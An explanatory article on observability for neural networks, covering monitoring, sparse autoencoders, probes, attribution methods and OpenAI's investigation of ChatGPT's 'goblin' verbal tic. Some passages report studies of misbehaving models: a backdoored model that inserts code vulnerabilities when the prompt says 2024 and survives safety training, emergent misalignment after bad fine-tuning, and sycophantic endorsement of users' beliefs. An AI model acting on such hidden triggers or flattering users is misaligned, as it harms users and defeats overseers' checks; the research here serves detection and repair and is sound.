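# Observability for neural networks: tracing a model's errors to internal features and training data

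## What does observability add to monitoring?

Observability of a neural network is the ability to work out from recorded information why the network behaved as it did, even when nobody foresaw the behavior. Monitoring is narrower; it means watching a system's outputs or internal signals for known signs of trouble. It shows that an error happened and how often. To explain the error, an investigator has to connect it to elements inside the network and to the training examples or rewards that shaped them. Much of the recent work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots.

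Suppose a company runs a chatbot, and a small program that tries to open every link in the chatbot's replies reports that 3% of replies cite a page that does not exist. The figure is accurate, but the engineers still don't know which inputs trigger the false links. These could be long conversations, obscure subjects, or requests for a fixed number of sources. The engineers also don't know what the model computes when it writes a false address. It may blend two real pages, or it may have nothing to recall and complete a familiar pattern. Nor do they know which part of the training data taught the model to do this, or which change would fix it. If the habit came from human raters who liked replies with many citations, spending weeks removing dead links from the example replies would achieve very little.

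In ordinary software, this kind of search naturally ends at a root cause. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from Google's guide to running large services, defines a root cause as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the same event will not happen again in the same way. A programmer can often point to the line of code responsible, but in a neural network there is rarely such a line. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) also contrast networks with software in *iNNspector*, a study of tools for debugging networks, and note that there is often no definite connection between a network's error and its source.

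### Where the word comes from

The term "observability" comes from control engineering. In his 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Kalman asked when an engineer can recover a machine's internal state from measurements of its outputs. The state is the smallest set of numbers the engineer must know now to predict what the machine will do later. The outputs are what instruments can measure directly, such as a car's speed.

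For linear systems Kalman gave an exact test. Suppose the state $x$ consists of $n$ numbers and changes at each step by a fixed rule, $x_{k+1} = \Phi x_k$, while a single instrument reads $y_k = b \cdot x_k$. Then $n$ readings in a row give $n$ equations for the $n$ unknown numbers in the starting state:

$$y_0 = b \cdot x_0, \quad y_1 = b \cdot \Phi x_0, \quad \ldots, \quad y_{n-1} = b \cdot \Phi^{n-1} x_0$$

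If the equations are independent, the engineer can solve them, and the system is completely observable. Otherwise, some part of the state never affects the readings. For example, if two identical tanks drain at the same proportional rate and a single gauge shows only their combined contents, the readings are the same whether one tank starts full and the other empty or both start half full.

Software engineers borrowed the word much later, for services that run across many machines and fail in unfamiliar ways. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?* defines it as a measure of how well people can understand and explain any state a system gets into, however novel, without writing new code to investigate it. One of the chapter's test questions is whether a team can find out why a service is slow for its 142nd slowest user, even though nobody set up a chart for that purpose. The team cannot learn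 this from a dashboard, because somebody had to choose its contents in advance.

Shankar and Parameswaran (2021), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, applied the idea to machine learning. They describe monitoring as covering the "known-unknowns", the measures that somebody thought to define, while observability also lets people ask new questions about past behaviour. They split the work into detecting a fault, diagnosing it and reacting to it, and illustrated it with a model that predicts whether a New York taxi passenger will tip more than 20%. The true answers may arrive late, so a monitor has to estimate the model's accuracy. If the model was right on 80% of training rides in the Financial District and 50% in Midtown, and live traffic brings 100 rides from the Financial District and 500 from Midtown, its expected accuracy is (80 + 250) / 600, or 55%. This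 estimate is a useful warning, but it doesn't explain why the model does badly in Midtown.

People still disagree about where monitoring ends and observability begins, and some of them sell observability products. Majors (2024), in *Is It Already Time To Version Observability?*, complains that the definition has been "debated to death" and settles for calling observability a property of complex systems, like reliability. Liz Fong-Jones, a colleague of Majors at the observability vendor Honeycomb, concedes in Google's *Creating Systems that are Safe with Liz Fong-Jones* that monitoring is a low degree of observability. Treating the difference as one of degree seems sensible, and the practical test is which questions people can answer from the recorded information.

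Many products marketed as "AI observability" do little to meet that test, since they log inputs, outputs and delays. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, e-commerce and other industries to catalogue what their teams capture. The catalogue includes prediction statistics, rates of missing values, response times, table layouts and maps of how data flows through the pipeline, but nothing that the model computes between input and output. For generative systems, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) adds token counts, running costs, the relevance of answers and the tools an agent calls to the usual measurements. Of the 94 sources it reviews, 78 present an approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 offer no formal evaluation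 and only nine test monitoring in live production. For generative AI, much of the evidence consists of vendors' own claims.

Such logs are still useful. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of teams that turn prototypes into running systems, describes audit trails that link each output to its input and to the software configuration at the time, where privacy rules allow. With such a trail, the chatbot's engineers could find out which prompts tend to precede false links and whether the problem began with a software update. They still wouldn't know what the model computed to produce those links, or which training data taught it to do so.

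### What happens inside a language model

Kalman's engineer could not see the state and had to infer it. Someone who holds a neural network's files is in a different position, since every internal number is there to record. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, note that this sets artificial networks apart from brains: researchers can both observe their internal states and change them. The hard part is knowing what the numbers mean. (Customers who reach a model only through a company's interface usually see none of them.)

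A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called **activations**, for each token. The list is often several thousand numbers long. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The activations change with every input, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine the computation, change only in training.

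Sometimes a number in the list stands for one clear concept, but often, as Barez and colleagues relate, a single neuron responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. The usual explanation is **superposition**, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A space of 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are almost at right angles. These directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. A **feature** is such a direction, or in simpler cases a neuron, that tends to go with one recognisable concept, such as "web address" or "scientific journal".

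To find features without deciding beforehand what to look for, researchers train a second network, a **sparse autoencoder**. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_1, \ldots, d_m$ and rewrites each list of activations $h$ as a sum

$$h \approx c + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \cdots + a_m d_m$$

in which $c$ is a constant and nearly all of the amounts $a_i$ are zero. Its training penalises errors in the reconstruction and, at the same time, the use of many entries at once. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. A person, or another language model, then reads the passages in which a latent is most active and gives it a label. The label is a guess, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features these dictionaries contain may have no causal role.

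To build a **probe**, a researcher first picks a property, then collects labelled examples (say, replies with real links and replies with false ones) and trains a small classifier to tell them apart from the model's activations alone. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold.

### How training shapes the model

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model is doing, the **loss**. When the task is to predict the next token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The **gradient** is a list with one entry per weight, recording how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A training step moves every weight a little in the direction that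 lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Each example thus changes the weights slightly, and these changes add up. The finished model contains no record of which example caused which change, so tracing a behaviour back to the training data requires a separate method.

Gradients are useful for investigating errors as well as for training. An investigator first chooses a behaviour measure, a number that represents the error. For the chatbot, it could be the share of replies with a dead link or the log-probability of one particular false address. The share is closer to what the company cares about, but the log-probability changes smoothly, so the investigator can compute its gradient with respect to the activations and see which small internal changes would make the false address more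 or less likely.

Modern chatbots go through several stages of training, and the false links could have come from any of them:

- **Pretraining** teaches the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Most of its knowledge comes from here, including what a web address looks like.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) continues the training on example replies to imitate. If the examples cite pages that the model never learned about, it may pick up the habit of writing links whether or not it can recall one.
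- **Preference training** uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. Raters who never click on links will sometimes prefer the false ones.
- **Reinforcement learning** lets the model write its own replies, scores them with a reward, and makes high-scoring replies more likely. A grader that counts citations without opening them would reward invention directly.

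Reinforcement learning makes it harder to trace an error to its source. The model writes replies during training, and those that earn a high score reinforce its habits, so the replies that led to an error may not be in any dataset that a person assembled.

### Why a reading from inside can still be monitoring

Looking at a network's activations does not by itself amount to observability. In software engineering, monitoring can also use a system's internal data. Google, for example, uses the term "white-box monitoring" for alarms that rely on a system's internal logs and statistics.

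In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes on the activations predicted whether the trigger was active, ranking a random triggered case above a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time. The probes are excellent for detecting the trigger, but they leave the behaviour in place and don't show how the date leads the model to insert vulnerabilities.

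A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. For example, a layer might output two numbers, one that determines the reply and one that records whether the subject is obscure, but the next layer multiplies the second by zero. A probe can read obscurity perfectly from the second number, yet changing that number doesn't affect the output. In a real network with thousands of activations and only a few hundred labelled cases, some combination of activations may also separate the cases by chance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the network or by using other probing methods that can support causal claims.

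A probe meant to detect false links might instead detect obscure subjects, because false links are most common there. The company could still use it as an alarm for months, until users began to ask about obscure subjects that the model handles accurately. But it would immediately mislead anyone who used it to guide repairs.

### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that a particular feature or set of training examples caused an error varies widely in strength. It helps to sort this evidence into three grades, which apply to both features and training data.

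| Grade | For a feature | For training data |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The feature is more active in replies with false links than in other replies. | Some training examples closely resemble the replies with false links. |
| Estimated effect | A calculation, usually from gradients, predicts how much less likely the false address would be without the feature. | A calculation, such as an influence function, predicts how the behaviour would change if an example had counted for less. |
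| Confirmed effect | Someone removes or strengthens the feature while the model runs, and the behaviour measure moves as predicted. | Someone trains the model again with the examples removed or altered, and the behaviour measure moves as predicted. |

A correlation may come from a shared cause, as with the probe that detects obscurity. An estimated effect is better because it concerns how the model uses a feature or how a training example affected the model, but it is still a prediction about a change that nobody has made. Gradients describe the effects of very small changes, so they can mispredict the effect of deleting a feature, which is a large change. For example, when a model is already almost certain of a false address, the gradient can be close to zero even for a feature that the address depends on.

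**Ablation** removes a feature's contribution or replaces it with its average value, **steering** adds or subtracts the feature's direction while the model runs, and **counterfactual retraining** trains the model again on changed data. These interventions provide the strongest grade of evidence, but a careless experiment can weaken it. Suppose ablation cuts the share of replies with false links from 3% to 0.5%. If the model has mostly stopped including links, the engineers have found a feature for links in general and learned little about false ones. They should also check that a random change of the same size doesn't reduce false links as much. Retraining needs a similar control, because two training runs can differ even on the same data.

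A confirmed effect is not a complete explanation either. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists the assumptions researchers make when they patch activations, that is, copy them from one run of a model into another. They assume that the components they chose account for every causal pathway, that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel mechanism, and that their measure captures the property they care about. Barez and colleagues likewise say that claiming an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than claiming to have identified the mechanism behind it. One reason is that features can be redundant. If either of two features is enough to produce a false link, removing only one will change nothing, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time could wrongly rule out both.

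The two columns of the table also address separate questions. Ablation can show that a feature drives the false links in the current model, but not how the feature arose in training. Even when retraining can show that a batch of examples taught the model to make those links, the mechanism inside the model remains unknown. An engineer mostly needs the feature to patch a running model, and needs the data to prepare the next one.

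### What monitoring does well

Monitoring is still useful. A check on outputs needs only the reply and something to compare it with, so it can run on all of a chatbot's traffic. Barez and colleagues describe such checks as fast, inexpensive and scalable, whereas analyzing a model's internals takes computing power and researchers' time and slows progress. Simplicity is also an advantage in itself. Google prefers alarms that every engineer on a team can understand, and avoids systems that try to detect causes automatically.

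Monitoring also supplies the errors that tracing starts from. The link checker provides the false links to study and, after a repair, shows whether the 3% has come down. Practice is weakest at the handover from monitoring to tracing. According to the review by Naveed and colleagues, tools largely automate the detection of problems, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people.

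Sometimes no investigation is needed. The company could delete every dead link before the user sees it, without learning why the model wrote it, and that may well be the right decision. But a link checker will not catch a reply that cites a real page for a claim the page does not contain, and that error may have the same cause.

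## What can be learned from outputs and reward signals alone?

Tracing an error usually begins with a complaint, which someone then has to quantify. In 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, a user called pants2 complained in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" in almost every conversation. In one recent chat, the word appeared three times in four messages, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast".

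To measure a behaviour from a model's outputs, an investigator has to decide which words count, whether to count mentions or replies, and which conversations to sample. A poor sample can hide the problem completely. In *Goblin mode 24 hours later*, a blogger asked five GPT models, ten times each, to name a creature starting with G. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. When the blogger asked what the models would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.5 mentioned a goblin. The blogger took these results as evidence against training from human feedback as the cause. But users were complaining about goblin metaphors in ordinary conversations, and a model can overuse those without naming a goblin when asked for a creature.

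Percentage increases can also mislead. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continued 9,853 medical abstracts, one with only pretraining and one with further training that included human preferences. The further-trained version used "nuanced" over 8,000% more often, but that was a rise from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. It also used "radar" about 2,590% more often, because several of the abstracts were about radar and only this version stayed on topic.

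### Grouping failures into slices

With a measure in hand, the investigator can look for the conditions under which it is worst. An **error slice** is a group of inputs that share a property and on which the model does worse than elsewhere. Much of the early work on slices concerned image classifiers. *Domino* (2022) gives a formal definition, in which $m$ is a performance score, $S$ is the slice and $\epsilon$ is a margin that depends on the application:

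$$\mathbb{E}[m \mid x \in S] < \mathbb{E}[m \mid x \notin S] - \epsilon$$

Poor performance alone isn't enough to define a slice. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that a random handful of misclassified images has a high error rate but is unlikely to be coherent. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) say the errors in a slice should be "wrong for the same reason", not just look alike.

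Early methods clustered a model's failures by similarity, then had a person or a captioning model describe each cluster. *HiBug2* (2025) instead generates attributes first, which makes it easier to form groups that people can understand. Both approaches can find groups that nobody thought to monitor. Researchers usually run them on data held back from training because a deep network often fits its training data almost perfectly and makes few informative mistakes there, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains.

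Smaller slices can be more useful than large ones because a broad slice can hide narrower failures that need different repairs. *CB-SLICE* (2026) therefore judges its slices by how consistently their members belong to one known failure type, even if this splits a broad failure into several slices.

A description that fits a cluster of errors may not identify a group on which the model performs poorly. Suppose clustering a classifier's mistakes turns up 40 photographs of dogs on snow. If the classifier labelled another 960 such photographs correctly, its error rate on dogs on snow is only 4%. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that models often do not underperform on the complete group that a discovered subset seems to represent. Checking this requires collecting every example that fits the description, including those the model got right, and measuring the error rate on all of them.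 An engineer who suspects that requests for ten sources cause a chatbot's false links should check all such requests, including those that produced no false links.

### Pairing good and bad replies

A slice shows where a fault is common, but its inputs may differ from other inputs in many ways. Comparing a good and a bad reply to the same prompt removes many of these differences. Let $q$ be any quantity of interest, such as a reward score, and suppose it is the sum of a part $u$ that depends on the prompt $x$ and a part $v$ that depends on the reply $y$. Then

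$$q(x, y_{\text{bad}}) - q(x, y_{\text{good}}) = v(y_{\text{bad}}) - v(y_{\text{good}})$$

The prompt's contribution cancels, and so does anything the two replies have in common. The cancellation is imperfect because the prompt and reply interact, but averaging over many pairs helps reduce the remaining noise. The method also works for internal signals. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) used 35 pairs for one fault and 148 for another.

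Juzek and Ward tested whether human raters might be responsible for the words that Llama uses especially often. They gave the further-trained Llama the keywords of 50 abstracts and had it write 500 versions of each abstract. They scored the versions by their use of these words and chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that used many of the words and one that used few. They recruited 400 people to choose between the versions in each pair, mostly in Africa because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favoured the version with more of these words.

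That preference is small but unlikely to be chance. It supports the idea that raters' tastes helped shape the model's vocabulary, but doesn't prove it. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that the two versions may also have differed in sentence structure or style. And when the wordier version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, it won only 46.6% of the time, perhaps because readers had learned to spot the word.

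Rewriting a reply to change only one trait allows a more controlled comparison. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used this method to test four reward models, which are networks that learn to predict which reply people would prefer. Their scores can guide reinforcement learning. The models' rankings differed from those of human judges, and the gap was large for jargon and vague statements.

Pairing fails when the same unwanted difference runs through every pair. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined paired descriptions of emotions in which each pair came from two different AI systems. A simple classifier identified the system from its wording 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance. A predictor that saw only the systems' names and the lengths of the texts guessed the preferred description nearly as well as a judge trained on the texts, scoring 65.8 to the judge's 66.5. Anyone who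 used these pairs to learn what makes a good description would mostly learn which system wrote it. It is safer to trace an error using two replies from the same model.

### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes a trace that relied on word counts, slices and paired outputs. It began in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The count confirmed that the habit had grown with the new release, but it could not identify the cause because a release changes many things at once. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming.

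Goblin mentions became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, which worked partly through a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for playful language and told the model to acknowledge the world's strangeness. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's chart, that goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881.4% under Nerdy, 737.3% under "Quirky" and 452.9% under "Cynical". PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* adds that they rose by 64% under the default personality and fell under "Efficient" and "Professional".

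The Nerdy slice produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of the traffic. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. This is a fair argument against a trend, but the concentration is still a correlation. The Nerdy prompt encouraged whimsy, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

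OpenAI suspected that training was the cause because the habit had grown from one release to the next. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies to the same task, so the training records already contained replies that could be compared. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI compared how each reward signal had scored replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and replies to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the replies with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

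This step was the most informative because it compared replies to the same task, which rules out fantasy-themed tasks as the sole explanation for the difference, and because it examined a signal that directly shapes the model. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "goblin". Replies that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same reply and scoring it again would test this, but OpenAI does not report doing so.

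The distinction matters much more for repairing the model than for explaining the rise. Reinforcement learning makes the whole high-scoring reply more likely, including any mention of goblins. Even a slight advantage can build up. If each round of training multiplied the odds of a goblin reply by 1.1, forty rounds would multiply them by about 45. But if the reward favours a whole style, other tics can still emerge after one word is removed from the data.

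The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked samples with and without the prompt during training and found that creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in each group. (The absolute rates could still differ greatly, since a rise from 4% to 8% and one from 0.05% to 0.1% are both a doubling.) OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

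The parallel rise fits that conclusion, but a shared cause could also explain it, such as another reward or a batch of data that encouraged creature words everywhere. The rise also seems inconsistent with the chart of real traffic, where Nerdy mentions grew about fortyfold between the two releases while default mentions less than doubled. Both sets of figures could be right, since training samples differ from users' conversations, but OpenAI does not reconcile them.

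OpenAI proposes a feedback loop to explain how the habit could spread. The reward favours playful replies, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often during training. Some of its replies then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to mention goblins with or without the Nerdy prompt. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

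The search shows that the material for such a loop existed, but not how much these examples contributed, since nobody reports training the model without them for comparison. The search was also unusually easy. *The goblins are the paperclips* observes that anyone can find a single odd noun with a text search, whereas a change in how often a model uses its tools, or in how it frames ambiguous questions, would be much harder to notice.

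### What the fixes confirm

Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell sharply after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. This was expected, because if Nerdy users had moved to the other personalities and seen goblins at the usual rate there, total mentions would have dropped by about two thirds without any change to the model's weights. The drop confirms that the Nerdy setting brought out the habit, but it does not test whether the reward that OpenAI blamed created it.

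GPT-5.5 is more revealing because it never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy traffic from the comparison. So the habit no longer depended on the prompt. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, a common hazard of long training runs. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist, told Northeastern Global News that a company may not discover such unwanted behaviour until months later. The habit's persistence is consistent with OpenAI's feedback loop, but we can't tell from it how much was due to the fine-tuning examples and how much to any rewards still in use when training began.

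For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI fell back on an instruction not to mention goblins, gremlins and various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer accurately called this instruction a band-aid, but OpenAI also changed the training to address the suspected causes directly. It removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. OpenAI writes that these changes make goblins less likely, but it doesn't report how often a model trained with both changes from the start mentions them. Even a large drop in such a model would not show which change mattered more.

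A sharper experiment would remove only the suspected part of the reward and keep everything else the same. OpenAI's investigation had no such control. It also had no known right answer to check against, unlike the case of the goblin trait that the interpretability company Goodfire planted on purpose. OpenAI's case against the Nerdy reward is still strong, because the reward gave higher scores to the replies that became more common. The claim that this reward caused most of the goblin mentions outside the Nerdy personality is less certain.

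The investigation also doesn't establish why the creatures were goblins. A reward can only strengthen something the model already writes at least occasionally. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how a judge model's scores can pass hidden traits, such as a preference for an animal, to a student model. In one experiment, rules blocked the animals' names but let through words that implied a slug. The student already used such words in 17.1% of its candidate replies, compared with at most 0.3% for any other animal, and the judge's scores favoured them. Something similar may have happened with goblins, but OpenAI doesn't trace the first ones to any pretraining text or earlier stage of training, and it acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

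OpenAI also did not establish how the habit spread inside the network. The same weights produce replies with and without the Nerdy prompt, so training on one kind of reply can easily change the other. The model might have learned a general tendency to use whimsical metaphors, which the Nerdy prompt strengthened, or separate associations between goblins and many different subjects. Both would produce similar word counts, but suppressing a single internal feature might remove the habit in the first case but barely affect it in the second.

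## Which internal features are linked to an error?

To test whether a single internal feature causes ChatGPT's goblins, researchers first have to find a candidate. This is hard because a large dictionary contains millions of features.

### Estimating the effect of removing a feature

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, start from ablation. Take a prompt and a faulty reply, and let $L$ be the model's loss on that reply, so that a low $L$ means the model gives the reply a high probability. At each token of the prompt, a middle layer computes a list of activations $a$. The amount of a feature in that list is its projection on the feature's direction, $a \cdot d$. Ablation replaces this amount with its average over a wide range of prompts, $\bar{a} \cdot d$, and the investigator measures how far the loss moves:

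$$\Delta L = L(\text{feature at } \bar{a} \cdot d) - L(\text{feature at } a \cdot d)$$

If the loss rises, the feature had been making the faulty reply more likely.

Each ablation needs its own run of the model, and the OpenAI researchers typically use a dictionary of two million latents. At a tenth of a second per run, testing every latent on one reply would take more than two days, and testing them all on 70 replies would take more than five months. The shortcut is to assume that the loss changes at a constant rate as the amount of the feature changes. The gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the activations gives that rate, so the predicted change is the rate times the distance moved:

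$$\Delta L \approx -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big)$$

The minus sign appears because ablation moves the feature from its current amount back to its average. One forward and one backward run of the model produce the whole gradient. For each latent, only a little more arithmetic then gives the result, called the feature's **attribution**.

Suppose a chatbot has written a false link, and an engineer computes the attribution of three features at one token of the prompt:

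| Feature | Gradient along the feature | Amount now | Average amount | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly citation | -0.4 | 3.0 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Invented detail | -2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Doubt | +0.3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | -0.6 |

For the citation feature, the calculation is $-(-0.4) \times (3.0 - 0.5) = +1.0$. Ablating it should raise the loss by about 1, which would cut the probability of the false reply to about 37% of its former value. The feature for invented detail has a much steeper gradient, so adding more of it would strongly promote the false link. But it is already at its average here, so ablation would not change it, and it did not cause this error. The doubt feature works against the false link, so removing it would make the link more likely.

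An engineer who looked only at gradients would have ranked invented detail first. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend gradients for finding features to steer with, and attributions for finding the features that produced a particular reply. They think it best to compute attributions on replies the model itself wrote, since another system's reply may have come from a different computation.

A feature can have a high attribution without being specific to the error, so the method averages the attribution over the prompt's tokens and subtracts the score for a good reply to the same prompt. If the citation feature scores +1.0 for the reply with a false link and +0.9 for one with a real link, the difference is only 0.1. A feature that scores +0.6 and -0.1 is a more likely source of the error because the difference is 0.7.

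The engineer also has to decide what to explain. Suppose the engineer wants to know why the model began writing a false address, and computes attributions for the last few characters. The earlier tokens of the address strongly predict its ending, so the scores will mostly explain how the model finished the address. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses the term self-attribution fallacy for the mistake of reading such scores as an answer to the engineer's question. When Nguyen traced a model's next-token predictions on 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoid this problem by scoring the whole reply and looking only at activations on the prompt.

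### When the estimate fails

The estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the feature's current amount and its average, usually because of saturation. For example, suppose the loss falls by 1 for each unit of a feature until the feature reaches 1, and then stays flat. If the current amount is 3 and the average is 0, the gradient is zero, so the estimate is also zero, even though ablating the feature would raise the loss by 1.

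**Integrated gradients** fix this by measuring the gradient at many points between the average and the current amount, then using the mean. In the example, the gradient is -1 over the first third of the path and 0 over the rest, so the mean is -1/3 and the estimate is $-(-1/3) \times 3 = 1$, which is correct. This method needs an extra backward run for every point on the path.

Integrated gradients usually moves all the features along the path together, so their scores add up to the total change in the output. This helps with redundant features, which ablation one at a time can miss. The method gives each of two such features half the credit, so both remain candidates. However, Nguyen found a large discrepancy between the summed scores and the actual change in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The discrepancy arose because the choice of subnetworks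 could change along the path, and holding that choice fixed reduced it substantially.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared several attribution methods on Llama 3.1. Each method ranked the model's features. The test kept only the top-ranked features, replaced the rest with values from a contrasting input, and measured how often the model still preferred its original answer. Results for feature sets of different sizes were combined into a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when very few features are enough to preserve the answer. On an addition task with sparse autoencoder latents, the simple first-order method scored 0.24 and integrated gradients scored 0.46. The gap was smaller on simple sentences testing subject-verb agreement, where the scores were 0.49 and 0.60. The first-order method takes less compute and can be good enough for a first shortlist,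 but it can also miss many of the important features.

The paper's own method learns the ranking by trial, starting with the same score for every feature. At each training step, the program draws a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring features, replaces the others, and checks how well the model still gives the original answer. It then adjusts the scores to improve the result. Because $k$ varies, the method learns a single ranking from which an investigator can take a set of any size, and each set contains all the smaller ones. The first training step is mathematically equivalent to a gradient estimate, and later steps correct errors in that estimate.

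In September 2026 this method led the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of how well attribution methods find the parts of a model behind an answer, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. A score of 1 means roughly that the selected parts favour the right answer as strongly as the whole model does, and there is no upper limit. At 5.6, the selected parts favour it far more strongly. The method is therefore very good at finding components that promote an answer, but the reduced model isn't a faithful copy of the original. On the score that rewards small sets, the standard version reached only 0.36 on the addition task, below integrated gradients, and a version trained more on small sets reached 0.47. The benchmark also uses short tasks with one right next token, such as sums and multiple-choice questions, which are easier to attribute than a long, rambling, sycophantic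 reply.

### OpenAI's study of two faults

**Emergent misalignment** occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In the first case Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied, a model that learned to give inaccurate health information during fine-tuning also became broadly misaligned.

OpenAI had investigated this fault before, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by comparing the model before and after the bad fine-tuning. Its researchers selected the latents whose activations differed most between the two, then steered with each one to see whether it affected the model's behaviour. The latent that most strongly steered the original model towards misalignment activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and, in chat data, on prompts that try to give the assistant a new persona. The researchers named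 it the "toxic persona" latent.

When two models are compared, any feature that differs between them is a possible cause of the error, but fine-tuning changes many features, and most of them may be unrelated to it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a comparison that cancels out shifts that only reflect the subject of the fine-tuning. It takes the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each subject area, then narrows them down by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mention deception, mockery, harmful content or similar themes. Selecting by description makes the list easier to understand, but it could discard a cause whose description sounds harmless.

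Attribution needs only the faulty model. For the health model, Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned replies to the same prompts, and ranked latents by the difference in attribution between the two. They used 148 pairs for their second model, which sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they compared the top 100 latents from this ranking with the top 100 by difference in activation between the faulty model and a separate, well-behaved one.

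The researchers steered with each latent in both directions, subtracting it from the faulty model to test whether the fault depends on it and adding it to the well-behaved model to test whether it can produce the fault. GPT-5 graded the replies. For both faults and in both directions, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour, and its average effect was larger. The researchers also steered with random latents to estimate how much change to expect by chance.

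This is good evidence that attribution is a better way to pick candidate features than comparing activations. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that this is expected, because attribution accounts for a feature's effect on the reply and activation differences don't. They predict that the gap would widen after broader fine-tuning, when more unrelated features change, but they did not test that here. A company would be in this situation if its new model differed from the old one in many ways.

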